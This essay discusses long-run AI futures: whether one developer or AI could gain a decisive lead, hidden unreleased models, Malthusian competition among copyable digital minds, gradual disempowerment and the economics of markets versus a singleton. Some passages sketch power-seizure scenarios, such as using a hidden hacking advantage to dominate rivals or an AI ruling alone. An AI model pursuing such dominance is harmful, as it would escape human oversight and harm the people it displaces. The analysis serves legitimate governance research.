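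Two of the same researchers, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, but they list several reasons why one might not last. AI may help mainly with the parts of research where results are easy to check. If two steps in training each accounted for half the cost and AI made one of them free, the total cost would only halve until someone improved the other. Such an acceleration would look more like the five-week spurt than like months of weekly doublings.

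Some forecasts about AI research concern automation and others concern speed, so they can be less contradictory than they sound. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent chance of an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters for the chance that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among people with strong forecasting records. Both forecasts could be right, since AIs might take over research just as further improvements become harder to find.

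### Leads that outsiders can't see

Epoch's rankings include only models with enough public test results, and developers don't always release their best models. Edwards and Emberson acknowledge that their figures may therefore understate the lag. The same problem applies to the 17 changes of lead, because a company could lose first place in the rankings while it has a much better model that it hasn't released.

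Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself. Selected partners were already using the model before its public release. According to Epoch AI, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. The partners used the model to repair their software, but a developer that wanted to attack its rivals could have kept such discoveries secret.

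Competition normally gives a company a strong reason to release its best model, since it earns nothing from a model it doesn't sell. That reason would weaken if the model became more valuable for the company's own research than as a product. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. It did not say what the share was, so the growth may have started from almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much any leading developer spends on running AIs for research. If developers published these figures regularly, it would help outsiders judge whether a company was holding back its best models to build better ones.

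Even a large hidden lead might cover only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely at first in tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than across the whole economy. A company with a huge lead in those tasks might still need outside workers to run its power stations and make its chips. But programming includes finding ways to break into other people's computers, so an advantage in it could be dangerous long before the company could do without outside workers.

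Even a dangerous lead might not be decisive. A government whose AI was 100 times less capable might still have submarines with nuclear missiles. To dominate that government, whoever had the lead would have to find the submarines, stop their missiles, or persuade the people in command not to fire. We can't tell from the figures on models or research speed how much more capable an AI would have to be to do that.

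## Can competition drive incomes down to subsistence?

If no AI developer gets far enough ahead to dominate, many owners will keep competing, as defenders of markets hope. But competition among minds that can copy themselves might leave nearly all of them with subsistence incomes. Bostrom treats this danger as a reason to want a singleton, so it matters to the case for markets even if nobody gains a decisive strategic advantage.

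### Twice the technology, four times the minds

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until it has absorbed any increase in the food supply. In a Malthusian outcome, the number of workers or minds grows until each earns only enough to keep going.

Suppose digital minds share everything they produce equally, and each costs 1 a year to run. If there are N of them, each has an income of

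A/√N,

where A measures how good their technology is. Income falls as N rises because more minds have to share the same land, energy and materials. With A at 100, a population of 2,500 has an income of 2 each, enough for every mind to pay for a copy of itself. Copying stops at 10,000 minds, when income has fallen to 1. If inventions then double A to 200, income rises to 2, but more copying brings it back to 1 once there are 40,000 minds. They produce four times as much as before and are no richer.

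Incomes rise in this model only while technology improves more than half as fast as the population grows. Humans have recently met this condition easily. Bostrom (2009) explains that Malthus's prediction failed because economies grew faster, and populations more slowly, than he expected. World output had been growing by about 3 per cent a year and population by just over 1 per cent, so average income had been rising by nearly 2 per cent. Digital minds could multiply much faster. If their number doubled every month, the technology level A would have to double every two months to keep incomes level.

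In a passage quoted by Econlib (2009), Hanson similarly says that wages rose because economies have grown faster than anyone could raise and train people. He put the median world income at about five times subsistence and expected it to fall eventually, either because people learn to make new people much faster or because growth slows.

### The lawyer who copies herself

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) describes how the process might start with an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy could start work at once, since it would need no childhood or legal training. If she thinks its wages would give it a life worth living, she may agree, even if the copy has to borrow money to buy its computer.

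Even if only a few lawyers were willing to copy themselves, wages would fall to about the lowest that any of them would accept, as long as there were too many of them to form a cartel. Many of the remaining contract lawyers would be copies of whoever would accept the least.

Hanson acknowledged that few people who would make productive uploads would work for bare subsistence today. But copying would multiply the few who would, and lenders would seek them out because they would be the most likely to repay. He therefore expected wages to keep falling until uploads could barely cover their living costs. He did not expect them to become as poor as possible, because an upload that rested enough to work well would do better than one that didn't.

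Hanson, who calls uploads "ems", developed the scenario in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). He told Gizmodo that pay for each type of job would fall to the cost of the computer hardware, plus a share of the cost of training, plus whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the work. Suppose hardware for a working life costs $10,000 and training costs $1 million. If 100 copies share the training, each must earn $20,000 over its working life, but if a million share it, each needs only $10,001. The last component might keep pay higher, since a mind with no close rival could charge more. A family of copies might also agree to limit its numbers to keep its price up, but this would work only until another family learned the job.

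Hanson assumed that uploads would arrive before AI as capable as a human, which now looks unlikely. His argument about copying doesn't depend on that, because companies can run as many copies of an AI model as they have chips for. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* suggests that AI able to replace people in every task might break the pattern of the last two centuries, in which wages rose despite automation. Wages might still rise for a while first. In the growth model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines initially raise wages by making the remaining human jobs more productive, but can later lower them by taking over those jobs. Rising wages in the early years of AI would therefore be weak evidence that they won't fall later.

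Even if comparative advantage keeps people employed, a wage that covers an AI's running costs might be far too low to pay for a person's food and housing.

### Landlords in a Malthusian world

The minds in the first model pay nothing for land and energy. If landlords instead own them and charge for their use, a new copy can earn only what it adds to total output, which is A/(2√N), half the average output per mind. The landlords receive the other half of total output.

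With landlords and A at 200, copying stops at 10,000 minds instead of 40,000. The minds produce 20,000 a year and earn 10,000 of it, which just covers their running costs. The landlords keep the other 10,000. Wages are at subsistence in both versions, but only the version with landlords produces a surplus. If nobody owned the land, another 30,000 copies would join in, adding 20,000 to output but costing 30,000 to run, so the 10,000 surplus would disappear.

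Hanson's hopes for ordinary humans depend on that surplus. He argued that uploads would increase total wealth, and that people who owned shares, land or loans to uploads could stop working and still get richer. Suppose 100 people own all the land in the model, and each needs 20 a year to live. They couldn't survive on a wage of 1, but each would receive rent of 25 a year if A were 100, and 100 a year if A were 200.

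This depends on people owning something before their wages fall. Most people's main asset is their ability to work, so Hanson suggested that they sell part of their future wages in return for shares in investment funds. He also worried about tax laws that encourage people to put most of their savings into a house. Even people who kept all their assets would probably own a shrinking share of the world's wealth, because copied uploads would reinvest more of their earnings. They would also need courts to keep protecting them when they could no longer protect themselves.

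To help people who would lose out, Hanson preferred taxing uploads and their copies to banning them. He noted that, if each copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich. In the model, the tax would also shrink the economy. With A at 200, a tax of 1 on each copy would cut their number from 10,000 to 2,500 and raise 2,500, but it would reduce rents by 5,000. A land tax could raise the same amount without this loss, and landlords would pay it instead of minds with nothing to spare. So the premise that nobody earns lasting rents is false if property survives, and governments could share those rents widely.

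### Would the copies be glad to exist?

Hanson also denied that low wages would be bad for the copies. He argued that an upload that keeps copying itself shows that it prefers many poorer copies to one richer one, much as parents choose the expense of children over a life of leisure.

Hal Finney, a fellow member of a futurist mailing list, objected that each upload's decision also lowers everyone else's wages, so the uploads might all dislike the result of choices that each made willingly (in Hanson 2000, *Re: Upload Economics*). His objection is strongest where nobody owns the land. With A at 200, going from 10,000 to 40,000 minds halves every existing mind's income and uses up the surplus. Where landlords charge for land, lower wages still hurt the existing minds, but landlords gain at least as much as those minds lose.

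Selection is another reason to doubt copies who say their lives are worth living. Hanson expected lenders to look for people with extreme and pliable values, and wrote that someone might use drugs or even torture to make minds more willing, rerunning the experiment from the same starting point until it worked. He didn't advocate this, and thought ordinary human variety would probably make it unnecessary. But if investors select minds for saying that life is worth living at any wage, their saying so is weak evidence that it is. On the other hand, most humans who ever lived were poor by modern standards, and it would be strange to conclude that most of their lives weren't worth living, so low income alone doesn't settle whether the copies' lives would be.

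### Losing to agents that only compete

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes how competition might change minds as well as their incomes. Agents that spend some of their resources on things they value for their own sake, such as play or friendship, could lose ground to agents that spend everything on competing. In the extreme case, minds might stop being conscious if consciousness didn't help them compete, and intelligent activity would continue with nobody there to enjoy it.

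Suppose two groups start equal. One reinvests everything and doubles every month, while the other spends a tenth of its income on what it enjoys and grows nine-tenths as fast. After 100 months, the first group has doubled 100 times and the second 90 times, so the first is about 1,000 times as large. At 3 per cent growth a year, the same gap would take about 2,300 years to develop, which is one reason people today can keep so many unprofitable habits.

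Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) makes a more general argument that doesn't depend on population growth. Whenever competitors can gain an advantage by giving up something they value, those who do so win, and the rest must do the same or fail. Once everyone has given it up, they are all worse off, because nobody has an advantage any more. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, offers the rise of farming as a historical example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Farming spread as a result, although hardly anyone would have chosen that outcome and nobody was in a position to reject it.

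Bostrom thought only a singleton could reliably prevent this, by changing incentives. In the example, a 10% tax on what the pure competitors reinvest would cancel their advantage. A government that ruled half the world couldn't enforce the tax, because the competitors would move to the other half.

A limit on copying would face the same problem. If the minds that share their output stopped at 10,000 with A at 200, they would keep their income of 2, but each could afford an extra copy and might want one. Hanson expected that without a world government or strong agreements, some country would allow uploading, and that even a world government might miss copies hidden by cryptography. Hiding a few copies might be easy, but millions would need a lot of chips and electricity, which inspectors could look for. Governments would have to police copying anyway to stop pirates, who Hanson feared could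 steal one copy of a mind and force millions of duplicates to work as slaves. So unrestricted copying isn't inevitable, but preventing it would require everyone with enough chips to cooperate.

Assadi lists two alternatives to a world government. States might coordinate strongly without one, or defence might become so much easier than attack that communities could safely ignore their competitors. If a world government has a 50 per cent chance, strong coordination has a 40 per cent chance without one, and strong defence has a 30 per cent chance without either, the chance of having none of them is 21 per cent. Assadi doesn't endorse any particular figures, but he argues that people need to be very confident about at least one of these conditions to dismiss the danger.

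Strong coordination might itself count as a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition, so Bostrom and Assadi disagree mainly about defence. A community with impregnable defences could let its members play all day, but it would still have to limit copying within the community.

Speed is a serious problem for any of these remedies. If a legislature took five years to respond to the two groups in the example, the pure competitors would already be 64 times as numerous. Digital minds could protect their values from accidental change by comparing backup copies and correcting errors, but selection can work without such changes if some of the first minds to be copied already care only about competing.

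### Who owns an empty star system?

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, applies selection to space colonization. He assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in an unclaimed star system, especially against probes traveling at a large fraction of the speed of light, so whoever arrives first gets it. After enough generations, the colonists at the frontier will be those who value whatever keeps them there. They turn what they find into more probes, most of which fail on the way. On average, only one probe from each system at the very front settles another system.

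Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Resources that take too long to exploit would survive, but colonists left behind would hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. As in the model without landlords, the surplus disappears because nobody owns the resource until somebody has spent a great deal to reach it.

Bostrom cites this race as another problem that a singleton could solve. But a singleton would also find it hard to catch a probe travelling at nearly the speed of light, so it would have to control the launches, or build its rules into every probe, before the race began. Hanson (2008) likewise argues that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

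Goldstein and Salib favour dividing space into clear, medium-sized bundles of private property, and would accept a rule that whoever seizes a resource keeps it. That rule would encourage people to use what they had claimed, but it would also reward them for racing to claim it. Auctioning the titles before anyone left would avoid that race, if the losing bidders could be trusted not to go anyway.

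Carl Shulman makes a strong objection to the race itself on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012). He imagines Locusts, who only want to expand, and Eudaimonians, who want to fill the universe with happy lives. The Eudaimonians can expand just as greedily at first and start on the happy lives once there is nothing left to claim. Shulman estimates that the extra instructions their probes would have to carry might slow them by only a trillionth. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Even that small lag would matter if the race went on forever, but the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach.

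A commenter, apparently Hanson, agreed that this could work but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Another doubted that settlers could defend their claims without spending everything on weapons. Selection may also have less time to work than Hanson's model assumes. *Space races* points out that the colonists in his model make short hops over many generations, whereas probes sent over very long distances would need only a few generations.

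Shulman's argument applies on Earth too. An agent with good values doesn't have to lose if it can postpone spending resources on those values until competition eases. But if rivals can always attack or outbid it, competition may never ease, and the competing minds might be miserable in the meantime.

### An economy that doesn't need people

People could also lose their place in the economy without a population explosion. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues worry that once AIs do most tasks better than people, demand for human labour will collapse, and the economy, culture and government will serve human interests less and less. Taxes on AI profits could keep people from starving. But as Goldstein and Salib report the argument, a state that relied on such taxes would have little reason to represent its citizens. AIs would also control a growing share of resources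 and decisions, so markets might increasingly serve AI activities instead of human preferences.

Goldstein and Salib reply that voters don't want to starve. If AI displaces workers on a large scale, the people who want redistribution will be a majority instead of a small, poor minority. Redistribution would also give them money to spend, so companies would keep making what people want even if AIs did all the work.

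They also dispute the comparison with rentier states, which live on income from sources such as oil instead of taxing their people. Under Hazem Beblawi's theory, which Kulveit and colleagues cite, a state is rentier only if most of this income comes from abroad and few citizens are needed to collect it. A state that taxed privately owned AI at home would depend on the owners, who could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production. Norway has huge oil revenues but relies on democratic consent and private companies to extract the oil, and its government still responds to its citizens.

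Redistribution answers the fear of starvation well, but it only partly answers the fear about markets. Suppose AIs produce 1,000 a year and the state gives half to its citizens. The citizens decide how to spend 500, and the AIs' owners decide how to spend the rest. The whole economy can still serve human ends if people own the AIs, but half of it may serve other ends if the AIs own themselves, as Salib and Goldstein have elsewhere proposed allowing. Goldstein and Salib complain that *Gradual Disempowerment* says little about who would own AI, and this omission matters a great deal.

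The correction about rentier states is fair, but it doesn't remove the worry behind the comparison, because a threat to stop production works only while the state can't seize the machines and run them itself.

Goldstein and Salib's other defence is that a leader who needs a majority of votes has to please a majority, wherever the tax revenue comes from. That holds as long as elections decide who governs. Drawing on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, they argue that elites accept elections because a lasting promise to share wealth prevents a revolution. They concede that elites would lose this reason to share if revolution became impossible, but suggest that new technology might arm citizens as well as the state. That is possible, but a society in which ordinary people can build terrible weapons would be dangerous in other ways.

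Copying threatens elections more directly. If every AI had a vote, whoever could buy the most computing power could run the most copies and decide the election. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying votes to AIs that only do what their owners want, capping AIs' total share of the vote, or limiting how fast AIs reproduce. So even their liberal order may need population limits.

International competition could weaken these protections. Goldstein and Salib accept that heavily taxing or regulating a company that owned all the AI would slow growth. A country that did this for its citizens' benefit would be like the group that spent a tenth of its income on what it enjoyed. If growth were fast enough, the country could fall far behind a less generous neighbour, and might then have to cut benefits or risk defeat.

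Kulveit and colleagues are therefore right that people's work may stop giving them influence over the state, and Goldstein and Salib don't rule this out. But *Gradual Disempowerment*, as Goldstein and Salib report it, doesn't show that voters couldn't spread the ownership of AI widely while governments still needed them. The two sides disagree more about whether voters would act in time than about what could go wrong.

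### Poverty first, or a singleton first

A Malthusian outcome doesn't rule out a singleton. In Chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says one might still form after a period in which many powers shared the world. Poor, competing minds might agree to form one so they could stop competing, or one family of copies might grow large enough to defeat the rest. But a late singleton might not restore what competition had destroyed. Assadi points out that competition can change what agents value, so those who gained the power to choose the future might want something that nobody would have wanted at the start.

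A singleton could also come first and allow a Malthusian outcome. It might not use its power to limit copying, and if it enforced only property and contracts, wages would fall as before. With A at 200, a generous singleton could stop the population at 10,000 and share out what the minds produced, giving each an income of 2. A selfish one that owned all the land would also stop at 10,000, since that number leaves the largest surplus, but it would pay each mind 1, leaving them as poor as they were under competing landlords, and keep the remaining 10,000 units of output.

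## Do markets lead to good outcomes?

Competing landlords and a generous singleton can get the same output from digital minds and waste none of it, but the minds are richer under the singleton. The best-known economic argument for markets, that they avoid waste, therefore doesn't show which outcome is better.

### What economists have proved

Goldstein and Salib rely heavily on the two fundamental theorems of welfare economics, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu put into their modern form in the 1950s. According to the first theorem, a competitive market in equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off.

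The proof starts by supposing that another way of using the same resources would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann could not have afforded her new goods at market prices, or she would already have bought them. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least as much as their old ones, or they would have bought the new ones and spent the difference on something else they wanted. The new goods must therefore be worth more in total than the old ones, so firms could have earned more by making them. But firms were already earning as much as they could, so the alternative is impossible.

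This proof depends on strong assumptions. Everything people care about must have a price, and buyers and sellers must know what they are trading. No buyer or seller can be large enough to influence prices. There must also be no externalities, which are costs or benefits to people outside a deal, such as smoke from a factory.

According to the second theorem, a market can reach any efficient outcome, however equal, if a government first redistributes wealth in lump sums that don't depend on anything people do. The theorem also assumes that there are no large economies of scale. This assumption fits AI badly, because a developer would never recover what it spent on training if competition pushed its price down to the cost of running each job. Either somebody has to subsidise the training, or the developer has to be able to charge more than each job costs to run.

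### Ninety-nine to one

In January 2026, Goldstein suggested that a good future might need little more than having several superintelligences instead of one, and taxing externalities. He thought that markets without failures would then maximise social welfare. Ord, who described himself as fond of markets, replied that this is a common misreading of the theorems, since an outcome can be efficient even if it is wonderful for one person and miserable for 8 billion. He allowed that Goldstein's proposal might exclude that extreme if it left everyone at least as well off as today, but billions could still live in poverty. He added that when a market reaches a good outcome through the second theorem, the transfer is often the main reason the outcome is good.

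An efficient market outcome can produce much less total welfare than another division of the same wealth. For example, if two people share 100 units of wealth and each person's welfare is the natural logarithm of her wealth, doubling anyone's wealth always adds the same amount of welfare. Splitting the wealth 99 to 1 gives total welfare of 4.6, while splitting it 50 to 50 gives 7.8. Both splits are efficient, because the only way to give one person more is to take it from the other. If one person starts with 99 units, the market will leave her with them. But moving one unit to the poorer person would raise the total to 5.3, because it would double her wealth and reduce the richer person's by about 1 per cent.

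Goldstein agreed and said his original comment had failed to explain the importance of redistribution. He still thought that markets combined with existing ways of taxing and redistributing were a better starting point than entirely new institutions. *Liberalism Forever* makes the point explicitly and relies on taxes and transfers to correct for inequality.

Growth can matter as much as distribution, however. An economy five times as large, split 99 to 1, would also have total welfare of about 7.8, so redistribution that slowed growth enough could do more harm than good. But the poorer person would have 5 units instead of 50, and many people would reject any way of adding up welfare that treats those two outcomes as equally good.

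### Market failures in the far future

Even efficiency depends on avoiding market failures, and Goldstein and Salib think several of these will become milder. They argue that most harmful externalities are local. A car crash hurts the people on that road, however many others live elsewhere. Scientific discoveries can benefit everyone, and each person's share of the cost falls as the population grows. Split evenly, a $1 billion discovery would cost a billion people $1 each, but a trillion people only a tenth of a cent each.

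This seems too optimistic about harms that spread the way discoveries do. An engineered disease could also reach everyone, and a larger population has more people who might release one.

They also expect AI to make bargaining easier. This matters because Coase argued in 1960 that people would bargain away externalities if bargaining cost nothing. Suppose a factory earns 10 from a process whose smoke does 15 worth of harm to a neighbour. If the factory has the right to pollute, the neighbour can pay it 12 to stop, and both gain. If the neighbour has a right to clean air, the factory can't afford to buy that right from him. The smoke stops either way, but in the first case the neighbour is 12 poorer.

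Goldstein and Salib borrow the term "Coasean singularity" from *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) for a world in which people bargain away every inefficiency and the main remaining question is who owns what at the start. That would make Ord's point about distribution more important. Shahidi and colleagues are more cautious. They expect AI agents to cut the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts, but also to make prices harder to compare and cause congestion. For example, if applying for a job took no effort, 1,000 people might each apply for the same 1,000 jobs, and employers would have a million applications to read. They leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* adds that a shopper can't see whether her agent found the best offer or steered her towards a sponsored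 one.

Easy bargaining also leaves two older problems unsolved. If the smoke did 1 unit of harm to each of 15 neighbours, each would prefer the other 14 to pay the factory to stop. And a factory owner who expects people to pay him to stop polluting has a reason to start, even if polluting earns him nothing else.

Markets also tend to neglect the distant future. Investors who discount at 5 per cent a year would pay only about 6 cents today for $1,000 in 200 years' time, compared with about $137 at 1 per cent. Goldstein and Salib hope that people who expect to live for thousands of years will be more patient, because they will have to live in the future they create. They concede that selfish investors would still prefer things that only they can enjoy, but think some of these investors would pay for research because they would live to benefit from faster growth. That research would also benefit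 people not yet born. However, a long-lived investor gains just as much from research that someone else pays for, so patience doesn't solve the problem of the 15 neighbours.

Innovation is perhaps the strongest argument for markets, since firms profit from inventing something useful and lose customers if they stagnate. But the first theorem assumes that no firm has power over prices, and an inventor needs that power. She has to charge more than the cost of making a copy to recover what she spent on the invention, and she can't do that if competitors sell copies at cost. A patent lets her charge more. The resulting inefficiency may be worth accepting if it keeps growth going, since an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year becomes about 370 times as large in 200 years. The case for markets then rests on how much innovation they produce, not on the theorem.

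Governments can also make matters worse by correcting one failure at a time. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that if an economy can't meet one of the conditions for efficiency, meeting the others may no longer be best. Breaking up a monopoly that pollutes, for instance, makes its product cheaper, so people buy more and pollution increases. Goldstein's two remedies could interact in the same way. If governments kept several superintelligence projects competing but didn't tax them for the risks they imposed on everyone else, competition might make them more reckless.

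### Could a perfect planner do better?

Goldstein and Salib also consider a world in which there is nothing left to invent and a superintelligent planner has all the information it needs and wants to maximise social welfare. They argue that even this planner could not produce a better outcome than a market with lump-sum transfers, although the planner might be cheaper to run. They are right if the theorems' assumptions hold. A planner that wanted to split the 100 units equally would do no better than a government that moved 49 units and then left people to trade. But this only makes the market as good as the planner, and it depends on lump-sum transfers, which real governments can rarely make.

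Suppose the richer person earns her 99 units by working. If the government takes everything she earns above 50, she'll stop working at 50, and there will be nothing to transfer. To have 49 to transfer, it has to charge her that amount whether she works or not, so it has to know that she could earn 99. She would gain by pretending that she could earn only 1. A government that could detect this pretence in everybody would already have much of the information that a perfect planner needs, so Hayek's doubts about what planners can know also apply to ideal transfers.

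In practice, governments tax income and spending and accept that people will work or buy somewhat less. A real planner would make mistakes too. Goldstein and Salib give a better reason for preferring markets: we can't make policy by assuming a perfect AI overlord. The choice is then between flawed institutions, and the theorems can't settle it.

Transfers also conflict with secure property. A government that can take any sum from anyone can expropriate anyone. If people expect it to take more later from those who have saved more, the transfer no longer works as a lump sum, and they will save less. For a singleton, this is another instance of the commitment problem.

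Goldstein and Salib argue that transfers would continue in a democracy because elected leaders have to please a majority, a point that comes from selectorate theory. For example, a leader with 1,000 units to spend in a country of 100 people can divide the money among her supporters or pay for a project worth 30 units to everybody. If she needs only two supporters, she can give them 500 each, but if she needs 51, each would get less than 20 and would rather have the project.

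A singleton that needs no supporters doesn't have to spend anything on anyone. Redistribution could continue under a world republic, which would still have to please about half its voters, but under an AI that rules alone it would depend entirely on what the AI valued. Goldstein's plan therefore needs several superintelligences, both to keep prices competitive and because a government can't tax an agent it can't coerce.

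### Trading with people who want something else

Even if several powers survive and each has plenty to trade, they might want very different futures. In *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2025, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether trade between people with different moral views could lead to a future that is close to the best possible. For example, suppose Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about littering. If he agrees to recycle and she agrees to stop dropping litter, both will think the world has improved.

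Gains from trade could be enormous in space. Suppose two groups own 50 galaxies each. The first owns the Milky Way and would be content with a pleasant human society there. The second wants as many happy beings as possible, wherever they live. If the first group trades its other 49 galaxies for something small that it wants at home, it loses almost nothing, and the second group ends up with nearly twice as many galaxies. Groups can also gain from trade if they differ in how long they are willing to wait or how much risk they will accept.

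Trade helps much less if both groups want as much as possible, value each extra galaxy as much as the last and don't mind when they get it. If neither sees any value in what the other would do with a galaxy, any exchange that gives one group 51 leaves the other with 49. Both groups could gain only by finding a use for galaxies that they both like. If one group cared about bliss and the other about wisdom, they might fill all 100 galaxies with beings who were both blissful and wise. If this achieved 90 per cent of what each group wanted, each would have the equivalent of 90 galaxies instead of 50.

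Such a compromise can at most double what each of two equal groups gets. A hundred groups could in theory gain more, but they would have to find a single society that was nearly ideal on a hundred different views. Groups with similar values might find it harder to compromise than groups with very different ones. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, two people who both care about worship but worship different gods could each probably strike a better deal with an environmentalist than with each other.

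Goldstein and Salib reply that this argument treats the amount to divide as fixed. One group could specialise in faster spacecraft and another in turning matter into computers, and both would gain from sharing the results. Every year of delay also puts more of the universe permanently out of reach, so even perfectly patient groups have a reason to hurry. If cooperating let the two groups reach 110 galaxies instead of 100, each could have 55 instead of 50.

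This shows that groups with linear values can gain from trade, at least until their technology stops improving. But it doesn't resolve MacAskill and Moorhouse's main worry. If people with the best values own only one-thousandth of resources, making the total 10 per cent larger will still leave them with about one-thousandth of it. Everyone would gain, but most of the universe would still go to much less valuable uses.

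The two pairs partly disagree about what to measure. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether the future will be nearly as good as possible, while Goldstein and Salib ask which institutions will do best on average. Goldstein and Salib compare a liberal society that is sure to achieve 45 per cent of the best possible value with a seizure of power by a small, well-meaning group, which would achieve 50 per cent if it succeeded but has only a 20 per cent chance of success. If failure is worth nothing, the seizure achieves 10 per cent on average, far less than the liberal society. These figures are only illustrative, and a 95 per cent chance of success would reverse the result.

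### Threats, and an empty table

Bargaining can also destroy value. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob gives her some of his wealth. Whether or not he pays, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed. A factory owner who pollutes to be paid to stop does something similar.

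Protecting Bob's property wouldn't prevent this, because the animals might belong to Alice. Better contracts might even help her. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to make agreements that nobody can break, and Alice could use the same technology to commit herself to carrying out her threat.

Even rare threats can do great damage. If people spent 1 per cent of all resources carrying them out, and each unit of cruelty outweighed 100 units of good, the harm would slightly exceed all the good done with the other 99 per cent. People with good values might also be less willing to make threats, and so lose much of their wealth to those who do. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied threats closely and aren't sure that everyone would agree to a legal system that prevented threats, or that it would last. Nobody could stop a singleton from threatening its subjects, though it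 could forbid them to threaten one another.

Another problem with concentrated power is that it leaves fewer people to trade with. If 1 person in 1,000 holds the best moral view and chance decides who gets power, a group of 10,000 rulers will almost certainly include someone who holds it. A group of ten has about a 1 per cent chance, and a single ruler has a 0.1 per cent chance. If the single ruler holds some other view, nobody with the best one has anything to offer her. Spreading power doesn't guarantee that these trades will happen, because a majority could ban something it doesn't especially value, even if a minority would give up a great deal for it.

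### What people choose and what is good for them

Whether markets lead to good outcomes also depends on what makes an outcome good. In the welfare theorems, people are better off when they get what they would choose. If someone buys a game and plays it until she is miserable, the purchase still counts as a success by that standard. Hedonists, who think only pleasure and pain matter, would judge the purchase by her misery instead. Other philosophers think friendship, art or knowledge is good for people whether or not they would choose it.

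Goldstein and Salib accept that markets could systematically miss such goods, especially if people's values became permanently fixed. But they deny that a good future requires people who care about goodness, because selfish people in well-governed markets still have to offer one another something useful. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this kind of exchange has made humanity far richer over the past few centuries, even though few people set out to do that.

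They doubt that the same process would produce nearly as much of everything else that matters. It might do so if welfare is all that matters and everyone who has the best experiences comes to recognise how good they are. People looking after themselves would then seek the experiences that are best for the world. But those experiences might be possible only for minds very unlike ours, in which case nobody could have them by pursuing their own interests. Selfish people would also have little reason to create happy lives that didn't benefit them.

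Markets might even create bad lives, such as those of digital servants, if these were useful. A servant that owns nothing can't pay for better treatment, so its suffering doesn't affect prices. The law could give servants wages or tax owners who mistreat them, but only if lawmakers care. The welfare of a servant designed to want only to serve would be harder to judge. It might be doing extremely well if welfare consists of getting what one wants, but on a hedonist view, we would need to know what it feels. Goldstein and Salib leave open whether AIs will have welfare that matters morally, and how it would compare with ours.

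MacAskill and Moorhouse see some hope in trade. If treating digital minds well is cheap, the minority who care about them could pay everyone else to do it. But each member of that minority might prefer to let the other members pay.

### Goods that everyone wants a little

Markets can fail to provide moral public goods, which are things many people want to exist for moral reasons but nobody values enough to pay for alone. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (Davidson, MacAskill and Mia Taylor, Forethought, 2026) gives an example with a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person can fill her galaxy with simulations of herself, which only she values, or with happy civilisations, which everyone values. She values a galaxy of her own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of happy civilisations.

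Each owner, acting alone, chooses simulations. If they all chose happy civilisations instead, each would get a million galaxies of something she values a thousandth as much, and would be a thousand times better off by her own standards. So a market among a million free owners can produce an outcome that every one of them would trade for another. An agreement to switch is hard to keep, though, because each owner would do slightly better still if the others switched and she didn't.

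Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor once hoped that AI would solve this with voluntary contracts, but they now think it surprisingly difficult. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs fails when one person refuses. If it needs only 90 per cent of people to sign, each person can hope to be among the other 10 per cent. Someone might even alter her own mind to stop caring about happy civilisations, so that nobody would ask her to contribute. These problems are a serious objection to the hope that easy bargaining will deal with externalities, but a much weaker objection to markets under a democratic government, which can tax everyone to pay for the shared good.

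A dominant agent would not need to persuade anyone to contribute to the shared good, but it might not want to pay for it either. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor consider a case with $100 trillion to spend and 10 billion people. Each person first wants some basic comforts, and then values her own simulations 5 billion times as much as the shared good.

| Who decides | Basic comforts | Own simulations | Shared good |
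|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | almost $100 trillion | nothing |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | nothing |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | nothing | $99 trillion |

In the last case, each dollar a person agrees to contribute is matched by a dollar from every other person, so it buys $10 billion of the shared good. That outweighs her preference for simulations, though it wouldn't with fewer than 5 billion people. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor conclude that power should be spread widely, but not among millions of independent states that nobody can tax.

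The result depends on what people want. If they tire of their own simulations, one ruler may spend more on the shared good than billions of separate owners would, because she has only one person's wishes to satisfy first. With some preferences, she would spend more than even billions of people acting together. People might instead give away a fixed share of their income, however much good it does. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 per cent of what their wealth could earn. If this behaviour continues, neither coordination nor the distribution of wealth would change the share that goes to the shared good.

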